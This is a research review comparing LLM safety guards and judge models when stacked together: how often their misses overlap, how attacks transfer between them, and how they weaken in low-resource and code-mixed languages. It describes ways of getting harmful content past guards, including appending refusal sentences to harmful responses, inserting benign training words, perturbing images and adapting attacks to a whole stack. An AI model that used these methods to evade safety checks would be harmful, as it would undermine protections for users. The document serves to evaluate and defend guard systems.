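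Pairs that included the guard model had a φ of only 0.01 to 0.11, mostly because the guard was much stronger than the other safeguards, so these low values are weak evidence of diversity. About 3% of attacks got past the guard, compared with 65% to 75% for the others. With rates of 3% and 72%, φ can't exceed about 0.11, even if every attack that beats the stronger safeguard also beats the weaker one.

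The test on shared inputs also showed that a high φ can be misleading. One filter and one probe blocked none of the 800 prompts at the thresholds chosen, so their φ was exactly 1, even though they share no special blind spot. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts, which reveals such cases at once.

Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the full stack and 3.0% against the guard alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the guard, attacks on the other six safeguards succeeded 57% of the time. Combining the results of the separate tests had predicted 47%, which underestimated the risk. The separate tests also predicted that the full stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, but it refused 83%. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way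 the model answers, and together they caused refusals that none caused alone. Guards that only read text should interact less.

The guard's strength also depended on the attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model rewrite the requests instead, 19% of attacks got past the guard, although this method tried about one-thirtieth as many prompts. Again, no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded the baseline. On Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, the attack succeeded too rarely to give a stable baseline.

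### General-purpose models as judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compares vendors more directly, though with general chat models instead of trained guards. These models decided whether to block actions that an AI agent proposed, such as deleting a production database. Yang used three Claude models from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and, on part of the data, a DeepSeek model, as well as a set of 174 fixed rules that search each action for known dangerous patterns.

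Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both models, but 5.2% did. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and Claude Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent judges would do as well as the pair:

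*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the judges' separate miss rates, which for two judges is the square root of their product. The value of *n* is 2 for two independent judges and about 1.3 for Haiku and Opus. In the next table, an action counts as missed unless the judge blocked it outright.

| Pair | *n* |
|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 1.22–1.32 |
| DeepSeek with a Claude model or GPT-5.5 | 1.26–1.34 |
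| GPT-5.5 with a Claude model | 1.34–1.44 |
| Fixed rules with a Claude model or GPT-5.5 | 1.86–2.09 |

Adding a second vendor barely changed the result. GPT-5.5's pairs look slightly better, but its verdicts came from an older collection with larger batches and no record of the model version. Among the pairs with reliable records, Yang therefore reports no advantage from mixing vendors.

The scoring rule can create such an advantage. GPT-5.5 asked for human review of 47 of the 560 actions, far more than any other judge. Counting these requests as catches lowers its miss rate from 9.8% to 1.4% and roughly doubles the gap between its pairs and the all-Claude pairs. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label raises the same problem. If a tester counts it as unsafe, a pair could appear to have diversity that would disappear in a product where nobody reviews such cases.

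Adding the rules to three judges caught about 22 more dangerous actions on average, while adding a fourth judge caught between five and six more. But the rules were not written for cloud systems, where they missed 53% of dangerous actions. Adding cloud rules cut the rule set's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Similarly, a guard's own score can improve without the guard catching more of what other models miss.

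The choice of statistic also affects which pair appears to share more errors. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. This ratio is about 4.7 for Haiku and Opus but only 1.3 for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard in Karne's test, even though φ is slightly higher for the two guards (0.51 against 0.43). When two guards each miss more than half the requests, their joint failure rate can't be much higher than the independent rate, so a low ratio is not reassuring.

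In one test of reviewing, adding a second model helped more than using the same model twice. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviews by one model found 64 of 150 known errors, while one review each by two models found 85, a gain of 14 percentage points. If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96. When the errors were counted another way, the gain was only 4.1 points, which could be due to chance.

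### Shared wrong answers on test questions

Much of the concern that models from different companies share errors comes from two studies of ordinary test questions. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer. According to Yang's summary, even models from different vendors do so in most cases where both are wrong. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model is worse at overseeing another model whose errors it shares.

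Goel and colleagues measure agreement on mistakes beyond what chance would produce. Raw agreement is misleading because two good models agree most of the time simply by being right. A chance-corrected measure compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two models that are equally accurate but make independent errors:

agreement beyond chance = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

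Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, the score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. For yes-or-no questions and equal error rates, the score equals φ. Multiple-choice questions provide more information because two models can be wrong in different ways, and independent errors would seldom produce the same wrong answer.

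In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts to predict which models share wrong answers. They measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, correcting for length and character frequency. Pairs of models whose responses had less structure in common gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation between this kind of diversity and shared errors was a modest −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

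The method is attractive to deployers because it needs no labelled test questions. But most guards return only a label or a score, so there is no text to compress. It might work on guards that write out their reasoning, but Tieman and Markou didn't test any.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim. Fifteen open models from five families judged whether claims were true. The main comparison of families used probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activations instead of its written answer.

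| Type of probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation with both types of probe, but false agreement barely fell with one type and rose slightly with the other. False agreement follows the same formula as the joint miss rate, so it also depends on how often each model is wrong. For two guards that each miss 20% of harmful prompts, cutting the error correlation (φ) from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower the joint miss rate only from 9.8% to 8.2%, and a somewhat weaker second guard would cancel that reduction. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs in the study, so the choice of specific models matters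 much more than whether they come from different families.

### How far these findings apply to guards

Test questions mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which guards inherit from their base models. The studies of shared wrong answers are therefore most relevant to misses that occur because a guard doesn't understand a text, such as a veiled threat or a message in an unfamiliar language. They are less relevant to misses caused by a maker's list of harms or choice of threshold. Each maker chooses these itself, so two guards could differ more on them than their base models do on a science exam.

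The trend that Goel and colleagues found may not hold for guards. Many guards are small models, well below the most capable ones, and their makers have trained them further for one narrow task. A second guard can also block harmless users, a problem that proved decisive in Karne's experiment and that question-answering tests don't measure.

Yang's judges are a closer comparison because they had to recognise danger. But they all worked from the same kind of written instruction, while guards learn different definitions in training. Guards from different makers probably share more misses than they would if their errors were independent, as five of Karne's six pairs did at the original thresholds. However, φ in one setting is a poor predictor of φ in another.

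None of these studies isolates the effect of adding a second maker to a stack of guards. Karne tested only one guard from each maker, so there is no same-maker pair for comparison. A suitable test would pair the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard, then pair the 8B version with another maker's guard that is about as accurate as the 4B one. Both pairs would classify the same labelled prompts and responses, including ordinary traffic, with thresholds set so that each pair raised the same number of false alarms. The value of the second maker would be the difference between the two pairs' joint miss rates. Karne has released the requests in all three wordings with the guards' scores, so part of this test would need only one more guard and no new prompts.

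## Whether a weakness in one guard carries over to others

Someone who gets past one guard can try the same input on the next, so a deployer also needs to know how often attacks transfer. The transfer rate from guard A to guard B is the share of inputs made to fool A that also fool B. Two studies from August 2026 seem to disagree about how high this rate is. One found that the same few sentences weaken guards from several makers, while the other found that images altered to fool one guard almost never fool another.

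### Refusals as a sign of safety

A guard that checks responses has to learn that a refusal is normally harmless. Feng and colleagues audited two datasets used to teach this. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled unharmful. In GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner family of guards, 19,636 of 19,750 refusals have that label.

The labels may well be correct, since a plain refusal does no harm. But WildGuardMix has no examples of responses that contain both a refusal and harmful content. A guard can therefore classify every refusal in the dataset correctly by detecting the refusal and ignoring everything else, the kind of rule researchers call a shortcut.

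The gap comes from how the Allen Institute for AI produced the responses. According to *WildGuard*, the team sent each synthetic prompt to several language models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. It then used GPT-4's labels to re-sort any responses that didn't match the instruction. This produced mostly clear refusals and clear compliance. The team also added 2,334 responses that were more complicated, such as answers with warnings, but most of these respond to harmless prompts.

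To test whether guards use the shortcut, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses from WildGuard's test set and added three short refusal sentences, one at a time, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They counted a failure when a guard flagged the original response but passed it with at least one of the refusals added. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that contained no refusal.

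| Guard | Base model | Training data | Failures, refusal sentences | Failures, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | Mistral 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Not fully disclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Not fully disclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
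| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Qwen3 | Not fully disclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Qwen3 | Not fully disclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| NemoGuard, 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Aegis 2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning, 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Aegis 2, with added explanations | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard already missed 33% of the original responses. An attacker who could try all three refusal sentences would get about 70% past it.

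The failure rate rose as the added text expressed a refusal more completely. WildGuard's rate was 5% with a fragment and 21% with the whole sentence, so the guard was reacting to more than a single word. Some of the guards also give a separate verdict on whether a response is a refusal, but this does not reliably warn of the failure. Qwen3Guard 8B's refusal verdict changed in only 19% of the cases where the guard wrongly switched from harmful to unharmful.

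WildGuard's failure rate is high partly because Feng and colleagues based their sentences on the most common refusals in WildGuardMix. With one other wording, WildGuard failed 7% of the time, compared with 19% for GuardReasoner 1B and 16% for Llama Guard 3 1B. Different sentences could therefore change the order of the guards in the table.

The study shows that several guards share a weakness, but it doesn't report how many altered responses got past two guards at once. The separate figures set an upper limit for some pairs. NemoGuard missed 29% of the original responses and failed on another 5.6%, so at most 34% could get past both it and WildGuard with these sentences. Adding NemoGuard to WildGuard would clearly help against this attack.

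### Training data or base model

Of the two most likely causes of this weakness, training data predicts it better than the base model does, though the table allows only a rough comparison. GuardReasoner 8B, Llama Guard 3 8B and NemoGuard all start from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, yet their failure rates are 16.0%, 6.4% and 5.6%. The two guards trained on Aegis 2 data have different base models, Llama for NemoGuard and Gemma for the other, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*. Their failure rates are nearly the same, and close to their control rates.

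NVIDIA also added 5,200 synthetic safe responses to Aegis 2, many of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of simply refusing. This could account for the difference, because a guard trained on more kinds of safe response may be less likely to treat refusal language as the mark of safety.

The comparison is not conclusive, because NVIDIA made both Aegis 2 guards and may have made other choices that helped. Model size also matters. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 failed almost three times as often as the 8B version, and smaller guards generally did worse in all three families with two sizes. A cleaner test would be to train the same base model on WildGuardMix with and without added examples of refusals that also contain harmful content.

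*The Illusion of Intent* also suggests that base models are not the main cause of shortcuts. It reports results for safety probes, which read a model's internal activations, on several base models. When the researchers removed telltale words from the prompts, the probes' AUROC (the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) fell from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes had learned to rely on those words whichever base model they were used on.

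Training data that protects a guard from one shortcut can still leave it with others. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether guards treat words common in harmless training prompts as evidence of safety by adding such words to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard accepted up to 20 of the prompts and NemoGuard up to 135. NemoGuard accepted roughly 40 even without the added words, but it was still much more vulnerable to them than WildGuard, the reverse of the result for refusals.

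Tasawong and colleagues tested each guard with words from its own training data, so the test doesn't show whether words that fool one guard also fool the other. But the two studies together suggest that these guards have partly different weaknesses, which is what a deployer wants from a second vendor. They also show why one successful test of a pair of guards is not enough.

### Repairing the weakness

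Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the refusal shortcut from seven guards, leaving out the two from NVIDIA because they had so few failures. In each guard, they identified the internal components most responsible for the shortcut and permanently switched them off. This affected 0.7% to 8.6% of components and required no retraining.

The repair cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, and WildGuard's from 37.7% to 2.9%. It also worked on BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the repair, where the average fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. It worked least well on GuardReasoner 1B, which still failed 11.7% of the time on WildGuard's test set.

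After the repair, the guards' average F1 on unaltered responses fell by only 0.3 points, but false alarms increased. Llama Guard 3 1B's recall rose from 64% to 77% while its F1 fell slightly, which implies that it flagged about 168 of 1,406 harmless responses, up from 79. For WildGuard, the number rose from about 29 to 47.

The team made and tested the repair with the same three sentences, so the results don't show how well it works with other wordings. The method also requires the guard's weights, which customers of a hosted service usually don't have. For open-weight guards, though, it takes few resources and can reduce a weakness that a second guard might share.

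### Images that fool one guard

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied guards that read images as well as text. They altered harmless photographs to make a chosen guard flag them, using changes meant to be too small for people to notice. Such an attack aims to make a service reject ordinary users' requests, so it produces false alarms instead of misses.

The altered images fooled the guard they were made for 76–86% of the time. They fooled the other three guards in the test only 0.7–3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the guards' vision encoders, which turn a picture into numbers the rest of the model can use. Each guard has a different encoder, and the changes to the images exploited details of one of them.

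The attack also failed to carry over between LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, two of the four guards, even though they come from the same research project. The protection therefore apparently didn't depend on having different makers. Guards with different encoders could give a deployer this kind of protection even if one maker built them all, while guards from different makers might not if they share an encoder.

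Shi and colleagues also had no reason to make their images work on several guards, because the attacker in their scenario may run a competing service and want its own guard to remain unaffected. The low rates therefore measure how often an attack transfers by accident, not how hard it would be to design one that fools all four guards.

### When weaknesses carry over

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits both results. It distinguishes attacks on the input, which all models receive in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal representation, which differs from model to model.

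Their simplest example has two models that give every input the same score but represent it differently inside. The first turns an input *x* into *H* internal numbers, φ(*x*), and computes its score as a weighted sum:

score = *w* · φ(*x*)

The second model uses the internal numbers *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is a rotation. The rotations cancel out, so both models give every input the same score, and an attack on the input works equally well on both.

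Now suppose an attacker changes the internal numbers by δ instead. The first model's score changes by *w* · δ, but the second's changes by *w* · (*Q*δ). If *Q* is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to move the second score the wrong way as the right way. For the attack that works best on the first model, the average size of its effect on the second, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is about

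√(2 / (π*H*))

With 4,096 internal numbers, this is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but the example shows that two models can behave identically without sharing a weakness of this kind.

If several guards have learned from their training data to associate refusals with safety, a refusal sentence in the text they all read can mislead every one of them, however much their internals differ. Guards that share no training data can also share a weakness because they take in text in similar formats.

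Many models that handle both text and images use an encoder and an adapter to translate each image into the language model's internal numbers. These translations differ so much between models that Gupta and colleagues compare an image input to a direct change to the model's internals. An earlier study of such models had found almost no transfer of image attacks. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on 16 such models, text attacks made for two of them sometimes worked on every prompt when tried on another model, and sometimes on none.

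Attacks on a model's internals can transfer to another model built from the same base. Gupta and colleagues compared 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, made by briefly fine-tuning it on three datasets, and found that such attacks consistently transferred between them. The versions' internal representations had an average similarity above 0.9, where 1 is identical, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Guards built from the same base model could therefore share weaknesses that don't come from their safety data, particularly if their makers changed the base model only slightly.

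This explanation still needs a direct test on guards. Gupta and colleagues studied general models, and the two August studies differ in more than the type of weakness. One used ready-made sentences to cause misses, while the other used computed changes to images to cause false alarms.

No one seems to have published a table of transfer rates between different makers' text guards. Researchers could produce one by collecting inputs that fool each guard and counting how many also fool each of the others. Comparing pairs of guards that share a base model with pairs that share training data would show which kind of sharing affects transfer more.

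### An attacker who can adapt to every guard

Low transfer protects a stack from someone who prepares an input for one guard and knows nothing about the others. It offers much less protection against an attacker who can test inputs on the whole stack. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found that each of five makers' guards, when faced with an attack chosen for it, passed at least 93% of the items it had previously flagged.

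When a stack blocks any input that at least one guard flags, an attacker needs a single input that passes every guard. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of passing each of two guards, and the guards' misses are independent. An attempt then has a 0.25% chance of passing both, so the attacker needs 400 attempts on average instead of 20. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

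If the guards share weaknesses and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.5, the chance of passing both rises to about 2.6%. The attacker then needs about 38 attempts on average, less than twice as many as against one guard. Diversity therefore helps against a persistent attacker mainly by raising the number of attempts needed.

These figures apply to an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts. One who does learn can target all the guards together. Gupta and colleagues built attacks on the internals of up to seven image classifiers at a time, and the attacks worked on those classifiers but rarely on new ones. So a single attack can beat every model in a known group even if it rarely works on others. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment is consistent with this, since attacks on six safeguards at once succeeded more often than expected from the separate tests.

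A deployer can make the search harder by limiting repeated attempts and not revealing which guard blocked a message, but an attacker can still download open guards and practise on private copies. It therefore helps to include at least one guard that outsiders can't copy or test freely, such as one the deployer has retrained on its own data. The attacker then needs an input developed on the other guards to fool the hidden one too, which is less likely when the transfer rate is low.

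## Low-resource languages and code-mixed text

A guard that handles a language poorly can miss harmful messages in it, even when they use no evasion technique. This is most likely in low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training, and in code-mixed text, which switches between languages or scripts within a message. If all the vendors in a stack trained their guards mainly on English and a few other high-resource languages, the guards may miss the same messages.

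### Why guards weaken outside English

The most obvious cause is a lack of training data. Alibaba offers Qwen3Guard for 119 languages and dialects, but according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Chinese and English make up nearly half of its training data, and 13 languages make up about 95%. For most of the others, the guard relies on what its base model learned from general text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on Astroware's guard for prompts, warns that a guard with a strong English F1 score can still perform much worse in other languages, because its training never covered the boundary between safe and unsafe content in them.

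Guard makers often fill the gap with translated English examples. Alibaba used its own translation model, Qwen-MT, to translate data into 15 more languages. Such examples teach a guard the vocabulary of another language, but the threats and insults are still ones that English speakers thought of.

Unfamiliar scripts add a technical problem. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, and software designed around English tends to keep common English words whole but split words in other scripts into many tokens. In the worst case, every byte becomes a separate token. A Bangla character takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a ten-character word would become 30 tokens. None of the guard studies below measures how many misses this causes.

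Recognizing some harms also requires local knowledge. A guard may interpret every word of a rumour about a religious group correctly but lack the information that similar rumours have led to violence in that region.

### The same responses in 17 languages

PolyGuard's test set contains the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, so scores can be compared directly across languages. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports guards' F1 scores for classifying the responses in each language. The table gives some of these scores in percent, with Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counted as unsafe.

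| Guard | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | All 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 78 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 78 | 72 | 70 | 77 | 74 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 77 | 72 | 69 | 64 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 70 | 67 | 63 | 63 | 66 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 75 | 72 | 71 | 44 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66 | 55 | 56 | 47 | 53 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 54 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

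WildGuard scores almost as high in Spanish and Chinese as in English, but 30 points lower in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 scores at least 10 points lower in all three than in English. ShieldGemma's scores are fairly even across the languages, but only because its English score is already low.

These figures probably come from Alibaba's report rather than from Wang and Li, who make a competing guard, because the averages match those that Lenin and colleagues cite from that report. The company that ran the tests therefore probably also makes the guard that holds up best.

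Ant Group retested several of these guards for *SingGuard* in June 2026. It measured an F1 of 80% for Qwen3Guard and 72% for Llama Guard 3, somewhat higher than in the table, but only 50% for WildGuard. Language can't explain WildGuard's lower score, because the same disagreement appears in English. On XSTest responses, Ant Group measured 59%, while Lenin and colleagues cite 95% from Alibaba. Ant Group used one interface for all guards and took the first safe-or-unsafe verdict in the output. WildGuard gives separate verdicts on the prompt and the response, so a format mismatch may explain its low scores.

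Reported scores differ even more on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of mostly toxic prompts. With "controversial" counted as safe, Qwen3Guard 8B has an F1 of 52% in *SingGuard* and 85% in Wang and Li's table. The lower figure is more believable. Ant Group measured 86% with "controversial" counted as unsafe, and Harsh and colleagues found that this choice had a similarly large effect on recall in English. In Wang and Li's table, the scores under the two settings differ by only 0.1 points, and another version of Qwen3Guard appears twice with different scores.

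In November 2026, Lenin and colleagues published the newest results on the PolyGuard benchmark's responses, for HaloGuard 2.0-Poly. The guard has an F1 of 87% in English, 74% in Thai and 64% in Hindi. From English to Hindi, the share of harmful responses it misses rises from 5% to 22%, and its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 13%. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so the problem isn't confined to small languages. The scores are probably optimistic, because the errors that guided the guard's retraining came from this benchmark.

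### African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of guards in African languages. It is based on questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote for a Google project. GPT-5 turned each question into a short policy. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it, and Google Translate put everything into the local languages. After filtering, 2,307 test items in ten languages remained. The table gives F1 in percent.

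| Guard | All in English | Conversation in an African language, policy in English | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| CultureGuard, 8B (NVIDIA) | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 37 | 2 | 1 |

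Qwen3Guard's score hardly varied across PolyGuard's languages, but it drops by more than half when the conversation is in an African language. NemoGuard detects almost none of the harmful content in these conversations.

PolyGuard and CultureGuard look steadier, but F1 may overstate their performance. If about half the conversations break the policy, as the design suggests, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%. CultureGuard scores exactly that when everything is in an African language, and PolyGuard scores lower. Abdullahi and colleagues also found that both guards missed more violations in English than in the African languages. This may be because the guards simply flag unfamiliar text more readily.

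A stack could therefore combine a guard that passes nearly everything in Yoruba with one that flags nearly everything. The two guards would rarely miss the same harmful text, so their joint miss rate would be low, but the stack would block most harmless text in Yoruba. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), which tested guards that monitor AI agents, likewise found that the effect of language differs in direction from guard to guard and is largest in a low-resource language. Nobody on the research team reads Swahili or Amharic, so the team checked those items with two judges and back-translation.

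The African test items have weaknesses too. Only four native speakers checked the translations, and each read 20 items in one language. Some languages have very few items, such as Nyanja with 39.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) relied more on native speakers, who collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions. They turned the claims into 440 requests for articles and translated the requests by hand into eight languages. The team then swapped in names from 195 countries, which produced 669,280 prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 43% of the English prompts, 50% of the Urdu prompts and 9% of the Igbo prompts. The first two versions of Llama Guard flagged no more than about 10% in any language, probably because they had no category for defamation.

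The Igbo result suggests a serious weakness, but all three guards come from Meta, so the study doesn't show whether another maker's guard would catch what they miss. It also included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether Llama Guard 3 flags more in Urdu because it interprets the claims more accurately or because it is more likely to flag any Urdu text.

### Text that mixes languages and scripts

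Many people write their language in more than one way. A Bangla speaker may use Bangla script in one message, then spell Bangla words in Latin letters and mix in English nouns in the next. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) tests six such forms: standard Bangla, Bangla in Latin letters, two kinds of Bangla–English mix, misspelled Bangla and regional dialect.

They took 482 prompts from existing safety tests and produced most of the other forms by rule, for example by replacing only the nouns with English ones. The dialect prompts came from a separate dataset. They held out 354 of the resulting 2,366 prompts for testing, and 204 of those were unsafe. Their own guard caught 88.5% of the unsafe test prompts. It is a simple statistical classifier, not a language model, and it uses words and short sequences of characters. It also receives extra versions of each prompt, with spellings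 tidied up and Bangla hints added for common words in Latin letters.

Real messages are probably harder for the guard than the test prompts, because people spell Bangla in Latin letters in many ways, while the rules that generated the test always spell a word the same way or vary it predictably. The guard blocks any prompt it can't classify confidently, so it also wrongly blocks many harmless prompts in dialect or with unusual spelling.

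Hassan and Hossain also report that without the guard, attacks succeeded at least 93.8% of the time against three chat models, including Claude Opus 4.8. This figure is doubtful because their scoring counts any answer in which it finds no refusal phrase as a successful attack. The guard's recall doesn't depend on that scoring.

There is less evidence from other regions. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) cites RabakBench, Chua and colleagues' benchmark for Singapore's languages, as an example of how difficult it is to evaluate safety in a regional setting. Developers seldom train guard models on code-mixed text. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that each HaloGuard 2.0 training record is in a single language, so the model only partly covers code-mixed messages.

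### Finding prompts that are risky in one language

A low score in Swahili could mean that a model is weak in Swahili generally, or that a few prompts cause trouble there. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a paper for the language-modelling conference COLM, separated these causes with item response theory. This method from educational testing estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the test-takers are chat models, and a correct answer is a safe response:

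P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, δ adjusts it for the language, β is how hard the prompt is in English, and γ is how much harder the language makes every prompt. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language.

If α is 1, δ is 0, and θ exceeds β by 2, the model responds safely 88% of the time in English. In a language with a γ of 0.5, the rate falls to 82% for an ordinary prompt and to 50% for a prompt with a τ of 1.5.

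The study tested 61 chat model configurations, made by running 16 base models with different settings, on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million responses. In Javanese, 44% of prompts had a τ larger than the overall effect of the language, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven non-English languages. The prompts with the highest τ were often about theft or weapons.

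Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations produced some of the extreme cases. A prompt about how to "hot-wire a car" became a question about how to warm one up, so a model that answered helpfully appeared unsafe. Native speakers also reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

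English, rather than a low-resource language, had the highest failure rate for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refuse one type of harm generally refuse others. If guards behave the same way, they will tend to fail on the same prompts, which would reduce the value of a second vendor. But the study tested chat models' refusals, and a guard trained to classify text may behave differently.

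### Whether guards miss the same items

Two guards can both score badly in a language and still miss different messages, but pooling results across languages makes this harder to see. Suppose each guard misses 10% of harmful messages in English and 40% in Swahili, and their misses are independent within each language. If the harmful messages are split evenly between the languages, each guard misses 25% overall. Both guards miss the same message 8.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% if their misses were independent overall, and φ is 0.12. A positive φ on multilingual traffic may therefore mean only that both guards are worse in Swahili, so a tester has to calculate φ separately for each language, as for each type of harm.

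Some guards miss so many of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX that their misses must overlap. Ant Group measured recall of 29% for Llama Guard 3, 39% for WildGuard and 27% for ShieldGemma 9B. At least 32% of these prompts therefore got past both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and at least 44% got past both Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

Granite Guardian caught 93% of the same prompts, so any pair that includes it would miss at most 7%. But its precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 61% of the harmless prompts, compared with 29% for Qwen3Guard 8B in its stricter setting.

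Most figures put much looser limits on how many harmful prompts two guards both miss. Llama Guard 3 missed 42% of PolyGuard's harmful prompts and WildGuard missed 36%, so the share that both missed could be anything from 0 to 36%. These figures also combine all 17 languages, so they don't show the miss rates for any one language.

Researchers who compare guards on multilingual test sets already have the verdicts needed to check whether two guards share a weakness in a given language. *BabelSafe* (2026), for example, compares 11 guards on seven multilingual test sets, including CSRT, whose prompts switch between languages. Translated test sets make the check especially clear, because a researcher could take the conversations that two guards both judge correctly in English and count how many both misjudge in Arabic. If the guards misjudge the same conversations far more often than chance predicts,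 they share a weakness in Arabic itself, not just trouble with the same difficult content.

### Translating first

A deployer can translate each message into English before any guard reads it. This lets every guard work in its best language, but makes them all depend on one translator. If the translator turns a threat into something harmless, no guard can catch it.

Suppose the translator loses the harmful meaning in 5% of harmful texts, and each guard independently misses 10% of the rest. The table compares this setup with guards that read the original text and each independently miss 40% of harmful texts.

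| Stack | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Two guards read the original | 16% |
| Two guards read the translation | 6.0% |
| Three guards read the translation | 5.1% |
| Two guards read the translation, one reads the original | 2.4% |

Translation helps a lot here, but adding more guards that read the translation can't remove the last 5%, just as adding guards can't catch a harm missing from every maker's list. A fairly weak guard that reads the original helps more than a third good guard that reads the translation. The last row is optimistic, though, because slang that confuses the translator may well confuse the guard reading the original too.

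Real translators can be much worse than 5% in the languages where guards need them most. When Abdullahi and colleagues scored Google Translate's output automatically, all 435 Swahili test items passed their quality threshold, but only 98 of 388 Igbo items did. They dropped Tumbuka because its average score was close to zero. These translations were from English, whereas a guard needs translations into English, which may be better. With code-mixed text, the software must also first recognise that a message in Latin letters is Bangla.

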